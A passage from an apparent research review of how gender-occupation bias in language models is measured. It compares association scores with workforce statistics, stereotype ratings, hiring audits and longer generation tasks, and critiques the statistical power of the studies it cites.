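| Job 1 | 90 | 80 | 98 |
| Job 2 | 95 | 70 | 90 |
| Job 3 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Job 4 | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| Model's tau with this column | 0.33 | 1.00 | |
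| Mean divergence from this column | 0.04 | 0.13 | |

The model ranks the jobs exactly as people do, so by tau it follows their beliefs. Its shares are nearly as extreme as the real ones, so by divergence it follows the workforce. (Its divergence from equal shares is 0.48.)

People's estimates of the share of women in a role tend to be less extreme than the actual share. *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms* (Garnham, Doehren and Gygax, 2015) compared British estimates for various roles with official figures. The average estimates ranged from 15 to 84%, while the official shares ranged from 0 to 100%. The paper suggests that respondents may avoid the ends of a scale because they know of exceptions or want to seem open-minded. Bas had to convert ratings from 1 to 7 into probabilities. If respondents avoided 1 and 7 in the same way, a model that assigned probabilities near 0 or 1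 would look further from their beliefs than it is.

The two results are compatible. Kotek, Dockum and Sun found that the order of the models' choices was closer to the order of the ratings, at least for "he". Bas found that how far the models leaned was closer to the statistics. A proper comparison would require running both tasks on the same list of jobs and applying both measures to each task.

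### Jobs that could tell the two apart

Even that study would be difficult to carry out with most lists, because people are good at estimating who does which job. For the 205 roles with sound official figures, Garnham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between people's estimates and those figures. A model that copied people's beliefs perfectly would therefore correlate at 0.85 with the workforce. The workforce shares account for 72% of the variation in the estimates (0.85 squared), so only the remaining 28% can show whether a model follows beliefs or the workforce. In Kazemi and colleagues' survey, Americans' beliefs correlated with labour data at 0.95, which leaves about 10%.

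The link between stereotypes and workforce figures is partly causal. *Stimulus Selection Based on Gender Ratios* sets out the usual argument that people absorb stereotypes as children, choose their work accordingly and face penalties if they don't. The stereotypes therefore help to produce the workforce that seems to confirm them. *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?* points out that a belief can be accurate and still do harm.

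Lists of jobs dominated by one gender are the least useful for telling whether a model follows workforce figures or popular belief, because the two are bound to agree about most of these jobs. In *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, Chen, C R and colleagues (2025) took 20 jobs from each end of the US workforce table, averaging 89.2% and 5.6% women, because they wanted labels that did not depend on anyone's judgement.

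To test whether a model follows workforce figures or popular belief, we need jobs on which the two disagree. Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, list ten occupations that people rate as neutral, among them cashier and attorney. In the WinoBias figures, 73% of cashiers and 35% of lawyers are women. A model that follows popular belief should therefore treat the two jobs alike, while one that follows the workforce should separate them by 38 percentage points. Photographers can't distinguish the two kinds of model, because people rate the job as neutral and about half of photographers are women.

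Garnham and colleagues found seven roles for which people's estimates were wrong by more than 50 percentage points: tailor, barber, probation officer, hunter, archivist, curator and butler. In every case, people overestimated the share of men. Most of these roles would make bad test items, because only the figure for barbers is sound. The other figures came from categories that were too broad, or from cells where the official source reports zero because the number was too small to estimate. An apparent error in people's beliefs is therefore often a mismatch between the role name and the official category. Among the 85 roles with questionable figures, the correlation between estimates and official shares was just 0.27.

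With enough jobs of this kind, a researcher could repeat Garg and colleagues' word-vector analysis on chat models, testing whether scores and ratings still agree after controlling for workforce shares. Kotek, Dockum and Sun do not report such an analysis, and neither does Bas.

### Response times instead of ratings

The Implicit Association Test, on which WEAT is based, measures how fast people sort words, and it may pick up associations that they would not report in a rating. In *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues compared 25 language models with the response times of 802,070 British and American participants in the test's gender–career version, which pairs men's and women's names with words for work and family. If a model reflects people's associations, words that people are slow to pair should have vectors that are far apart.

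The large language models, from the Llama and Mistral families, had a mean correlation of 0.46 with the response times, and the best reached 0.66. The older word2vec models averaged 0.21, although the best reached 0.60.

These figures are absolute values, and in the large models the correlations had the wrong sign, with people responding faster when two words were further apart. Porshnev and colleagues attribute much of the relationship to the materials, which mix first names with ordinary nouns. People respond faster to names, and the large models also place names differently from nouns, which could explain the strong correlations without any reference to gender. It doesn't explain their sign, because the researchers report shorter distances for names, which should make the correlation positive. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence that the models reproduce people's associations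 between gender and careers. The test also contains no individual occupations, so its results cannot be compared with workforce shares job by job.

### Newer models

The contrast between 0.67 and 0.50 still rests on four models from 2023, though later studies have repeated parts of the pronoun task. Giachino, Rondina and colleagues (2025) adapted it to Italian in *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models*, using job titles that are as neutral as the language allows. Given a manager and an assistant, GPT-4o mini took "she" to be the assistant in 97% of answers and Gemini 1.5 Flash in 100%. With "he", GPT-4o mini chose the manager in 94%. Given a school principal and a teacher, it chose the principal in only 32% of answers with "he" and 7% with "she", showing both a stereotype and a general preference for the teacher. All three job pairs in the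 study differ in rank, so it is hard to separate assumptions about jobs from assumptions about who is in charge.

Models also make gender-related errors on sentences that have a right answer. In *Correct-Detect* (2025), GPT-4o correctly resolved 52% of unambiguous sentences with male pronouns or names and 35% of those with female ones, while people did about equally well on both. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) gives WinoBias examples in which Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models resolve an anti-stereotypical sentence correctly but choose the stereotyped job when the same sentence contains a language learner's mistakes. *GRUFF* (2026) reports stereotyped errors in German.

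Winogender also agrees poorly with another test of the same bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) applied it to 16 reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training. Six leaned male, four leaned female and six showed no significant lean. On StereoSet, which compares stereotyped with anti-stereotyped text, 12 of the 16 tended to score the stereotyped text higher, including three of the six with no significant lean on Winogender. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.38 and not significant, which is weak convergent validity for benchmarks that researchers often treat as interchangeable.

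Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor before and after learning that one of the two people had performed surgery. Both models combined the base rates with the new information about as well as people do. But when asked to judge a person who had reasoned in the same way, they condemned that person more strongly than human participants had. Whether a model's answers match workforce figures may therefore depend on whether the prompt reads as a calculation or as a judgement about people.

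The broadest recent comparison does not cover occupations. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, gave ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026 childlike sentences about things such as dolls and action figures, and had them imagine the writer. On a scale from 0 (always the stereotyped gender) to 1 (always the other), the models averaged about 0.15. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 treated feminine and masculine sentences almost alike. Qwen3.6 never attributed a masculine sentence to a girl but quite often attributed a feminine one to a boy, while Mistral Small 4 tended to do the opposite. Earlier work on three GPT models had found only the pattern seen in Mistral, so results from one company's models do not reliably apply to others.

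## Whether association scores predict bias in applications

Most researchers who measure a model's gender associations worry about how the model will affect people, for example when it sorts job applications. Labour statistics can't show whether association scores predict those effects, because a score could match the workforce's gender makeup exactly and still be useless for predicting which applicants a hiring program rejects.

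An intrinsic metric, such as WEAT, is computed from the model's word vectors or probabilities. An extrinsic metric measures how differently an application built on the model treats groups of people. One example is the gap in accuracy between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical WinoBias sentences. Intrinsic metrics take less work because they don't require building the application. If they predicted extrinsic metrics, that would be evidence of predictive validity, which a comparison with the workforce cannot provide.

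### Recognising surgeons from their biographies

The usual example of an extrinsic metric comes from *Bias in Bios*, by De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019). They collected 397,340 short English biographies from the web, covering people in 28 occupations. They removed each biography's opening sentence, which names the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. Recruiting software might do something similar when it searches for candidates.

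The true positive rate is the proportion of people in an occupation whom the classifier recognises as belonging to it. For the simplest classifier, which uses only the presence or absence of words, this rate was 71% for male surgeons and 54.5% for female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so a recruiter who used it to choose which surgeons to contact would make the existing imbalance worse.

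Across the 28 occupations, the gap in true positive rates correlated with the percentage of women at 0.82 to 0.86, depending on the classifier. The percentages came from the biographies, not from official statistics. As with Winogender, a close match with the gender make-up of jobs is a sign of bias here. Deleting first names and gendered words such as "she" and "Mr" reduced the correlations only to between 0.71 and 0.74. Other words still indicated gender, and a separate classifier identified it correctly in 65.5 to 68.2% of the cleaned biographies, where chance is 50%.

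The gap can reflect more than the classifier's reaction to gender, since female and male surgeons may have different specialities and describe themselves differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also swapped the pronouns and removed the names, leaving everything else the same. This changed between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions.

### Three studies that found little agreement

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption, common in debiasing research, that a lower WEAT score makes applications fairer. They knew of no earlier study that had tested it.

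The researchers trained word vectors, computed the WEAT effect size, built an application on the vectors and measured its bias. They then made the vectors more or less biased and repeated the process. To change the bias, they either removed sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" from the training text or edited the finished vectors to move "she" away from "housekeeper" or towards it. The applications were a pronoun resolver, tested on WinoBias, and detectors of hate speech in English and Spanish. The researchers compared precision (the proportion of a system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the true positive rate) between groups.

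No relationship between WEAT scores and bias in applications held across the experiments. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation for pronoun resolution with word2vec vectors. FastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling, showed no significant correlation. In English hate speech detection, higher WEAT scores went with a larger gap in recall when the researchers edited the vectors, but a smaller gap when they edited the text. None of the Spanish gender tests showed a positive correlation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised researchers to test applications directly and to stop using WEAT to measure progress in debiasing.

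In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) studied this question in 19 models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. For each model, they calculated how much a metric's scores varied between groups, such as women and men, and correlated these variances across the models. One intrinsic metric was a version of WEAT adapted to these models, with pleasant and unpleasant words as the attributes. Another was based on Kurita and colleagues' log-probability score. The last column of the table shows the results after the researchers replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with non-toxic and toxic ones.

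| Extrinsic metric (gender) | WEAT version | Log-probability score | WEAT version, toxic words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in toxicity detection | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Errors in hate-speech detection | −0.12 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 | −0.28 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 | 0.54 | −0.46 |

Matching the words to the application raised all three toxicity correlations, but only one by much. The 0.91 correlation was also calculated from fewer models, because the researchers excluded those unsuited to generating text. The study is weak evidence about occupational scores because none of these tests concerns jobs.

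Delobelle and colleagues also studied occupations and found that the intrinsic scores did not even agree with one another. They drew 20 random sets of ten jobs from a list based on American labour statistics and scored each set with SEAT, the sentence version of WEAT, using different templates. If the templates are interchangeable, a set of jobs that looks biased in one should look biased in the others. But the scores from "There is the [job]" and "The [job] is there", which use the same words, had a slightly negative correlation.

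Researchers had chosen such templates because they seemed to carry no meaning. Delobelle and colleagues tested this by comparing the model's probabilities for gendered words in each template with those for "This is the". The divergence was only 0.05 for "That is the", but it was 0.83 for "The [blank] is a [blank]", which was also supposed to be neutral. That was higher than the 0.72 for a deliberately loaded sentence about a nurse with superior technical skills. The association scores were more stable when computed from the vector of the job word alone instead of one for the whole sentence.

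Such low parallel-form reliability also limits the correlations a study can find. In classical test theory, the expected correlation between two measures is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If both have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.5.

Delobelle and colleagues then trained five models on Bias in Bios and compared the gaps with the intrinsic scores. Most of the correlations were negative, and some were strong. They say they expected negative correlations because the gap increases with bias. That would make sense for a score that falls as bias increases, but a WEAT effect size rises. With five models, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, so this comparison can't validate a metric or rule one out.

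### Comparing like with like

One objection is that these studies often compared measures of different things. The WEAT lists that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used cover careers and family, mathematics and the arts, and science and the arts, while WinoBias covers occupations such as physician and secretary. A model could link mathematics with boys without linking medicine with men, and a low correlation between the two measures would then be correct.

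Orgad and Belinkov (2022) showed in *Choose Your Lenses* that how well an intrinsic score predicts bias in an application can depend heavily on the text used to compute it. They used RoBERTa models trained to predict occupations from Bias in Bios, some on the original biographies and others on versions balanced by gender or stripped of gendered words. Their intrinsic metric, compression, measures how easily a classifier can extract gender from a model's internal vectors. When they computed it on the biographies, it predicted one of the extrinsic metrics with an r² of 0.567. When they computed the same metric on WinoBias sentences, r² was 0.025 for the same application.

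The extrinsic metrics were not stable either. On the original test set, the gap in precision correlated at 0.71 with the percentage of women in each occupation. After Orgad and Belinkov gave every occupation equal numbers of women and men in the test set, the correlation was −0.80 or −0.89, depending on how they balanced it. The correlation for the gap in true positive rates changed only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.75.

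An invented example shows how which gender has the higher precision can change. Among 100 nurses and 100 doctors, a classifier recognises 95% of the female nurses and 80% of the male nurses. It also mistakes 10% of the female doctors and 3% of the male doctors for nurses.

| | 90 of the nurses and 30 of the doctors are women | 50 of each are women |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of "nurse" for women | 96.6% | 90.5% |
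| Precision of "nurse" for men | 79.2% | 96.4% |
| Gap in precision (women minus men) | +17.4 points | −5.9 points |
| Gap in true positive rate | +15 points | +15 points |

The first test set has only ten male nurses, so misclassifying a couple of male doctors as nurses noticeably lowers the precision for men. A study that correlated an association score with the precision gap between men and women could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same classifier, depending on the test set. When an association score fails to predict bias, the score is not always the cause.

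Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, reran the English part of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' experiment with WEAT words matched to each task. For pronoun resolution, they computed WEAT on the stereotypically male and female jobs in WinoBias, with "he", "him", "she" and "her" as the gendered words. For hate speech, they used the words most typical of hateful tweets and of tweets about women or men. They produced 45 sets of vectors with different amounts of bias. The table gives the range of rank correlations across both kinds of vector and several measures of the gap between groups.

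| Application | WEAT with matching words | WEAT with the original lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun resolution (WinoBias) | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate-speech detection, by gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

An occupational association score can predict how an application treats occupations, but the result is narrower than the correlation of 0.9 suggests, because the researchers matched the words they edited as well as the words they tested. For the left-hand column, they moved the WinoBias jobs and their near neighbours towards or away from the gendered words, and both metrics changed. For the right-hand column, they mainly edited words for science, art and family, which may have left little change in the job words for WinoBias to detect. The experiment shows that both metrics respond when someone changes the association between "physician" and "he", but not that unedited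 models with higher scores treat people worse.

Even with matching words, a WEAT score of zero did not guarantee fairness. At zero, the pronoun resolver's F1 score was still about 0.1 higher on pro-stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones.

Katô and Miyao suggest that hate speech is different because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful, and WEAT measures only single words. WinoBias tests which of two jobs a model matches to a pronoun, which is very nearly what WEAT measures. The more closely an intrinsic test resembles an application, the better it is likely to predict bias there, but the less work it saves. A developer who doesn't yet know how customers will use a model can't choose the matching words in advance.

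### Chat models and their own decisions

Chat models raise the problem in a new form because many refuse to state stereotypes openly. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave eight such models a written version of the Implicit Association Test. The journal version appeared in PNAS in 2025 as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*.

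The prompt lists words such as "wedding" and "office" in random order, with an instruction to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is the proportion of Julia's words that are stereotypically female, plus the proportion of Ben's words that are stereotypically male, minus 1. It is 1 if every word follows the stereotype and 0 if the names make no difference. The test also covers race, religion and health, and the models showed significant bias for 19 of its 21 stereotypes.

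In the matching decision task, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggests which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. All the models except the smallest Llama 2 model showed similar levels of bias, usually assigning Julia the wedding workshop.

Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks to test whether the associations predicted the decisions. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68. If GPT-4 made the biased choice 50% of the time at a score of 0, it would make that choice 73% of the time at a score of 1.

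However, GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt. It wrote a list pairing Julia with weddings just before it assigned the workshops, so it may have been staying consistent with that list. A program that screens job applications would have no such list in its prompt. The researchers combined the tasks because psychologists relate associations to behaviour within individuals. That is a reason to pair the results, but it doesn't rule out the consistency explanation. A cleaner test would compare results across separate conversations or separate models. Across the eight models, the larger ones tended to have higher association scores but not more biased decisions, which does not support using the scores to predict bias.

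Bai and colleagues also report that the prompt score predicted decisions better than a score based on vectors. The comparison puts the vector score at a disadvantage because the vectors came from a separate OpenAI embedding model, not from GPT-4.

GPT-4 showed more bias when choosing between two people than when judging one. When it judged a single student, it answered yes for women studying science 91% of the time and for women studying humanities 100% of the time, a much smaller difference than in the paired task. A program that scores one résumé at a time might show less bias than the workshop test suggests. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning before answering also lowered some of the bias on the word-association test.

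### Audits of hiring decisions

A résumé audit gives a model applications that differ only in a name or another sign of gender and compares its decisions. *Fragile preferences* describes the findings as mixed, with some studies reporting little or no bias, others a preference for men, and more recent ones a preference for women. In its own tests, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman from pairs of one man and one woman 54.8% of the time. The order of the candidates had a much larger effect, with the model choosing the candidate in its favoured position in 92.8% of these pairs.

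The wording of the job advertisement also affects the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models, including Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, rate candidates from 1 to 10. Women averaged 6.72 when the advertisement used agentic language, which stresses traits such as drive and independence, and 7.53 when it used communal language, which stresses cooperation and care. Men's scores did not change significantly. The same model might therefore look fair or biased depending on which advertisements an auditor uses.

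Models can also describe groups differently even when they make equal decisions about them. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) categorized the adjectives that models used for candidates with matched résumés. In one comparison, words for warmth made up 7.0% of GPT-4o-mini's adjectives for Asian women and 4.9% of those for Asian men.

Two audits come closer to occupational statistics. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) analysed about 40 million recommendations by language models, calculated how often the models favoured women in each official occupational category, and found clear patterns of traditional occupational stereotyping. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), set in Japan, reports results separately for male-dominated and female-dominated roles. Both audits relate hiring decisions to the type of job, but a link between the two would not validate an association score unless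 someone had also measured the score.

In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each permitted answer so that software can act on the top one. The tasks included 70 kinds of yes/no decision, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa. Five of the six gave women more favourable probabilities than men, by at most 1.5 percentage points on average. Changing only the stated gender changed 1% to 3.5% of the top answers.

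In another part of the study, the models guessed which of two people fitted a gender stereotype when the text gave no evidence. One of the models that mildly favoured women in the yes/no decisions named the stereotyped person in 81% of the cases where it named anyone. A model's stereotype score therefore does not necessarily show who will benefit from its decisions.

Havinga also shows why small associations can matter. Given children's phrases with no clue to the writer's gender, one model assigned an average probability of 0.59 to "girl" rather than "boy". Because the software takes only the most probable answer, 89% of the answers that named a gender were "girl". An association score based on probabilities would have made this preference look much weaker than it is in use.

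No published study appears to have tested whether occupational association scores predict how the same model treats women and men who apply for those jobs. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) measured both pronoun associations and classification gaps for the 28 Bias in Bios occupations, but identifying someone's occupation from a biography is a different task from hiring. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared hiring decisions with an internal score for how much expertise a model attributes to a person. It found no significant gender differences in either, so it could not show whether the score predicts gender bias in hiring. The score also measures perceived expertise rather than the link between an occupation and a gender.

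The missing study would need an association score for each of several dozen jobs and matched applications from women and men for the same jobs, with the order of the candidates and the wording of the advertisements varied. The model would have to do the association and hiring tasks in separate conversations. A general preference for women would shift the hiring gap in every job, so the study should test whether the gap varies from job to job with the association score. It should also test whether women's share of each job's workforce predicts the gap. If that share predicted the gap just as well, there would be little reason to compute the association score.

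## Short tests against stories, personas and language exercises

Lum and colleagues gave chat models a short test of occupational gender bias, had them write longer texts about the same occupations, and checked whether the test predicted the gender balance of those texts. This kind of comparison is missing for hiring.

Lum and colleagues call such short tests "trick tests" because their situations are contrived and lack context. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), for example, has a model guess whether a generic girl or boy is better at maths, a question few users would ask. They want tests based on realistic use and tangible effects, or RUTEd (pronounced "rooted"). A RUTEd test should resemble something people do with a model, and its designer should be able to say whom a bad result would harm.

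### One short test and three longer tasks

The short test compares the probabilities of male and female words directly after "{occupation} is". The occupations were the 40 from WinoBias, half of them mostly female and half mostly male. The three longer tasks used the same list:

- Bedtime stories of up to 1,000 tokens, about a child who grows up to have the occupation. They might influence which jobs children think are open to them.
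- User personas of up to 150 tokens. These are sketches of fictional customers that designers use when they plan a product, so a bias could affect whose needs the product serves.
- Exercises for learners of English, of up to 100 tokens. The prompt asked for a very short paragraph with many third-person pronouns.

The models were three sizes of Meta's Llama-2, four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B, all since superseded. They generated 30 texts per occupation and task, or 64 for Flan-PaLM, for a total of nearly 49,000.

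Lum and colleagues labelled a text male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and female otherwise. They dropped texts with no gendered pronouns. The rule suits personas and exercises, which are about one person. A bedtime story may also include a mother, a brother and a teacher, whose pronouns count towards the label, and a tie makes the story female. Lum and colleagues report no check of these labels against human readers' judgments.

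The short test has no sampling error, because the researchers read the probabilities directly. The longer tasks do, and the researchers had to estimate it. If a share p of an occupation's n texts is male, the difference between the male and female shares is 2p − 1, and its variance is 4p(1 − p)/n. Skew averages 40 such differences, so its variance is the sum of the 40 variances divided by 40². The error is largest when p is 0.5, where 30 texts give each difference a variance of 0.033 and skew a 95% interval of about ±0.06. This is small on a scale from −1 to 1.

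The formula fails at the extremes. If all 30 carpenters in a sample are men, it gives an error of zero, even though a model that makes 95% of its carpenters men would produce such a sample about one time in five. Small samples also raise the neutrality score, which gave the Flan-PaLM models a slight advantage.

### Nine correlations from seven models

The main comparison covered only seven models, because word probabilities were not available for GPT-4 and Mixtral. For each metric, Lum and colleagues ranked the models by the short test and by each longer task, then calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. They give no intervals for these correlations, so the approximate 95% intervals in the table come from the usual Fisher transformation for a sample of seven.

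| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | −0.07 (−0.79 to 0.73) | 0.57 (−0.35 to 0.93) | 0.36 (−0.56 to 0.88) |
| Personas | −0.25 (−0.85 to 0.64) | 0.54 (−0.39 to 0.92) | −0.36 (−0.88 to 0.56) |
| Exercises | 0.18 (−0.68 to 0.83) | −0.39 (−0.89 to 0.53) | 0.54 (−0.39 to 0.92) |

The average correlation is 0.12, and Lum and colleagues conclude that the standard metrics have "no significant correlation" with the more realistic ones. That is true, but a study this small would probably have found the same even if the short test were moderately useful. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, the study would have had roughly a one in six chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, the true correlation would have to be about 0.9. The seven models may also provide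 less information than seven independent ones would, because they come from only two families, and models in the same family tend to share training data and methods.

Few benchmark designers consider this problem. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that only 16% used any statistical test. It advises researchers to justify their sample size and statistical power.

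The nine correlations together are more informative than any one of them. If the true correlation between the short test and the longer tasks were 0.8 for every task and metric, an observed value of 0.57 or lower would turn up about one time in five. A single value that low would mean little, but nine out of nine would be very unlikely. The nine are not independent, since they come from the same models and the same texts, but even if they count as only three independent results, the chance of all of them being that low is below 1%. The study is therefore good evidence against a strong general link between the short test and the longer tasks, and weak evidence against a moderate one.

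### Choosing the least biased model

When choosing a model, whether the short test picks the right one matters more than a correlation. Among the three Llama-2 models, the one with 13 billion parameters scored lowest on all three metrics in the short test. In the longer tasks it scored lowest in three of nine cases, as often as a random choice would be expected to. In a 2024 preprint, Lum and colleagues had used WinoBias pronoun questions for the stereotype score, and the same model came out best in two of nine cases, so the choice of short test made little difference here.

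When Lum and colleagues used the short test to choose among all seven models, they got the wrong one in all nine cases. Random choices would also miss all nine about a quarter of the time, so this doesn't show that the short test is worse than guessing. But if the test were right half the time and the cases were independent, it would miss all nine only about once in 500 attempts. For a buyer, that is more worrying than the correlations. The criterion is harsh, though, because it counts a miss even when two models with nearly equal scores change order.

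### The longer tasks disagree with one another

The comparison among the longer tasks included all nine models. Averaged over the three metrics, the rank correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. These figures are as uncertain as the others, since even nine models still give less than a one in four chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

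If the tasks really are unrelated, the short test could not have correlated strongly with all of them. No test can correlate above 0.58 (1/√3) with each of three mutually uncorrelated measures, and only a test equivalent to their average would reach that limit. The short test's apparent defect may therefore be partly due to the models not having a single level of gender bias that shows up in everything they write.

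The study's appendix includes one sample text about an auditor for each task and each Llama-2 model, nine in all. All three bedtime stories are about a boy who loves numbers, while all three language exercises are about a woman. Two of the personas are women and one is a man. Nine texts are too few to prove a pattern, but they illustrate how a model can lean toward male characters in stories and female characters in exercises.

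### Ranking jobs instead of models

Lum and colleagues made three further checks, all on Llama-2. One tested for mode collapse, in which a model keeps producing nearly the same text, so that 30 stories provide little more information than one. They used a sentence-embedding model to find the most similar groups among 10,800 texts, read them, and found enough variety. They also reworded the prompts, using ten versions of the short test and ten of each longer task, and compared the results occupation by occupation.

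This last comparison shows whether jobs that lean female in the short test also lean female in the same model's longer texts. The table gives the rank correlations over the 40 occupations, with scores averaged over all ten wordings. Each cell lists the results for the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter models, in that order.

| Metric | Stories | Personas | Exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | −0.34, −0.29, 0.29 | 0.07, 0.38, 0.10 | 0.27, 0.23, 0.21 |
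| Skew | 0.51, 0.34, 0.39 | 0.43, 0.45, 0.33 | 0.66, 0.57, 0.46 |
| Stereotype score | −0.65, −0.35, −0.20 | 0.67, 0.89, 0.80 | 0.77, 0.68, 0.82 |

Lum and colleagues say that these correlations are stronger than those across models but still tend to be close to zero. The table does not support this for skew or the stereotype score. All nine correlations for skew are significant at the 5% level, which with 40 occupations requires a correlation above about 0.31.

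The negative stereotype scores for stories look like a contradiction, but a difference in general lean could explain them. In this invented example, a model leans towards women in the short test and towards men in stories:

| | Women, short test | Women, stories | Stereotype score, short test | Stereotype score, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90% | 40% | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Carpenter | 60% | 10% | −0.20 | 0.80 |

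The nurse is 30 points more female than the carpenter in both tests, yet the stereotype scores rank the two jobs in opposite orders. A lean in the same direction in both tests would instead inflate the correlation, which may have happened with the personas and exercises. Skew is the safer measure here, because adding the same amount to every job doesn't change their order.

The study's summary relies partly on some odd correlations between a single wording of one test and the average of ten wordings of the other. Most of these correlations are near zero. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the averaged short test correlates at 0.89 with the averaged personas but at 0.01 with the personas from the original wording. Both correlations can be correct only if the original wording's stereotype scores correlate at no more than 0.47 with an average that includes them. That would be strange, since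 the study describes the longer tasks as less sensitive to wording than the short one. Misaligned lists of occupations would produce such a pattern, but this is only a guess.

If the skew results are right, the short test helps show which jobs a model treats as female but is little help in judging which of several models is more biased. Models can all associate carpenters with men and receptionists with women, yet differ in how far they lean overall. Most comparisons with labour statistics correlate scores with workforce shares across occupations within one model, so even a very high correlation gives no reason to trust the metric for ranking models.

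Compared with the longer tasks, the short test also exaggerated the relative female lean of the most female jobs within Llama-2, such as housekeeper, and made jobs in the middle, such as lawyer and baker, look more male. Lum and colleagues present this finding as exploratory.

### How realistic the longer tasks are

Lum and colleagues chose their tasks from media reports about how people use chatbots, and they say that nobody has validated the tasks for realism. They used no prompts from real users and did not test whether the texts affect anyone. They write that an English teacher should not rely on their exercises to choose a model.

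The persona prompt specified a person "using an LLM-based product". One Llama-2 model generated an auditor with a Master of Laws, a degree also abbreviated to LLM, so the output seems to be based on the wrong meaning of the abbreviation. A designer would presumably have avoided this ambiguity by naming the product.

How researchers access a model can also affect the results. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) tested models on 401 prompts from a bias benchmark and a safety benchmark, using both the programming interface that researchers use and the ordinary chat window, with and without web search. The outcomes differed, so even a realistic prompt may not produce the response a user would see.

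This weakens the study's conclusion in one respect. If the longer tasks are poor stand-ins for real use, a short test could fail to predict their results and still predict bias in real use, though nothing suggests that it does.

### The case for testing each use

Lum and colleagues recommend that anyone who deploys a model test it in the setting where people will use it, at least until someone devises a general benchmark that works. This recommendation does not depend on a conclusive null result, because a company that cites a BBQ score to show that its assistant has become fairer is making a claim about use, and should have evidence that the score predicts use. In the abstract published with the conference proceedings, Lum and colleagues write only that there "may not yet be evidence" for treating standard benchmarks as reliable proxies. A study with low power can support that statement,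 but not the claim that the benchmarks are useless. They expect the benchmarks to remain useful, partly because complex prompts do not always bring out what a model's word probabilities reveal.

A publisher of language textbooks can follow this advice easily by generating a few thousand exercises and counting the pronouns. It is harder for the developer of a general assistant, who can't list all its uses. If results for stories don't carry over to personas, a handful of tests won't show how the assistant behaves in its other uses. Gadhia and colleagues also tested models with narratives because open-ended writing is close to how people use models, but a narrative about a carpenter's working life is only one kind of writing.

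### Studies since 2025

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with more models. Testing about 30 models would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. With 30 texts from each model per occupation and task, the study would need 108,000 texts, which is no longer a large number.

Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, analysed 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models. They accepted the argument for testing the use itself and did not include a short test. Their prompts combined 12 kinds of narrator, such as a grandmother or an uncle, with 35 countries. Each combination had two versions, which differed only in whether the story was for a daughter or a son. Words about agency, including ambition and assertiveness, were 8.5% more frequent in stories for sons, and words about communion, which covers warmth and relationships, were 6.7% less frequent.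 All 15 models with enough usable stories showed differences in the same direction, 14 of them significantly. The study provides little evidence about occupations, because words from its career list appeared only 320 times in all the stories.

It does include a small test of whether a model's internal associations control what it writes. In a Llama 3.2 model, the child's gender was easy to read from the internal state. But when the researchers replaced that state with the one from the matching prompt for the other gender, the stories changed no more than after random alterations of the same size.

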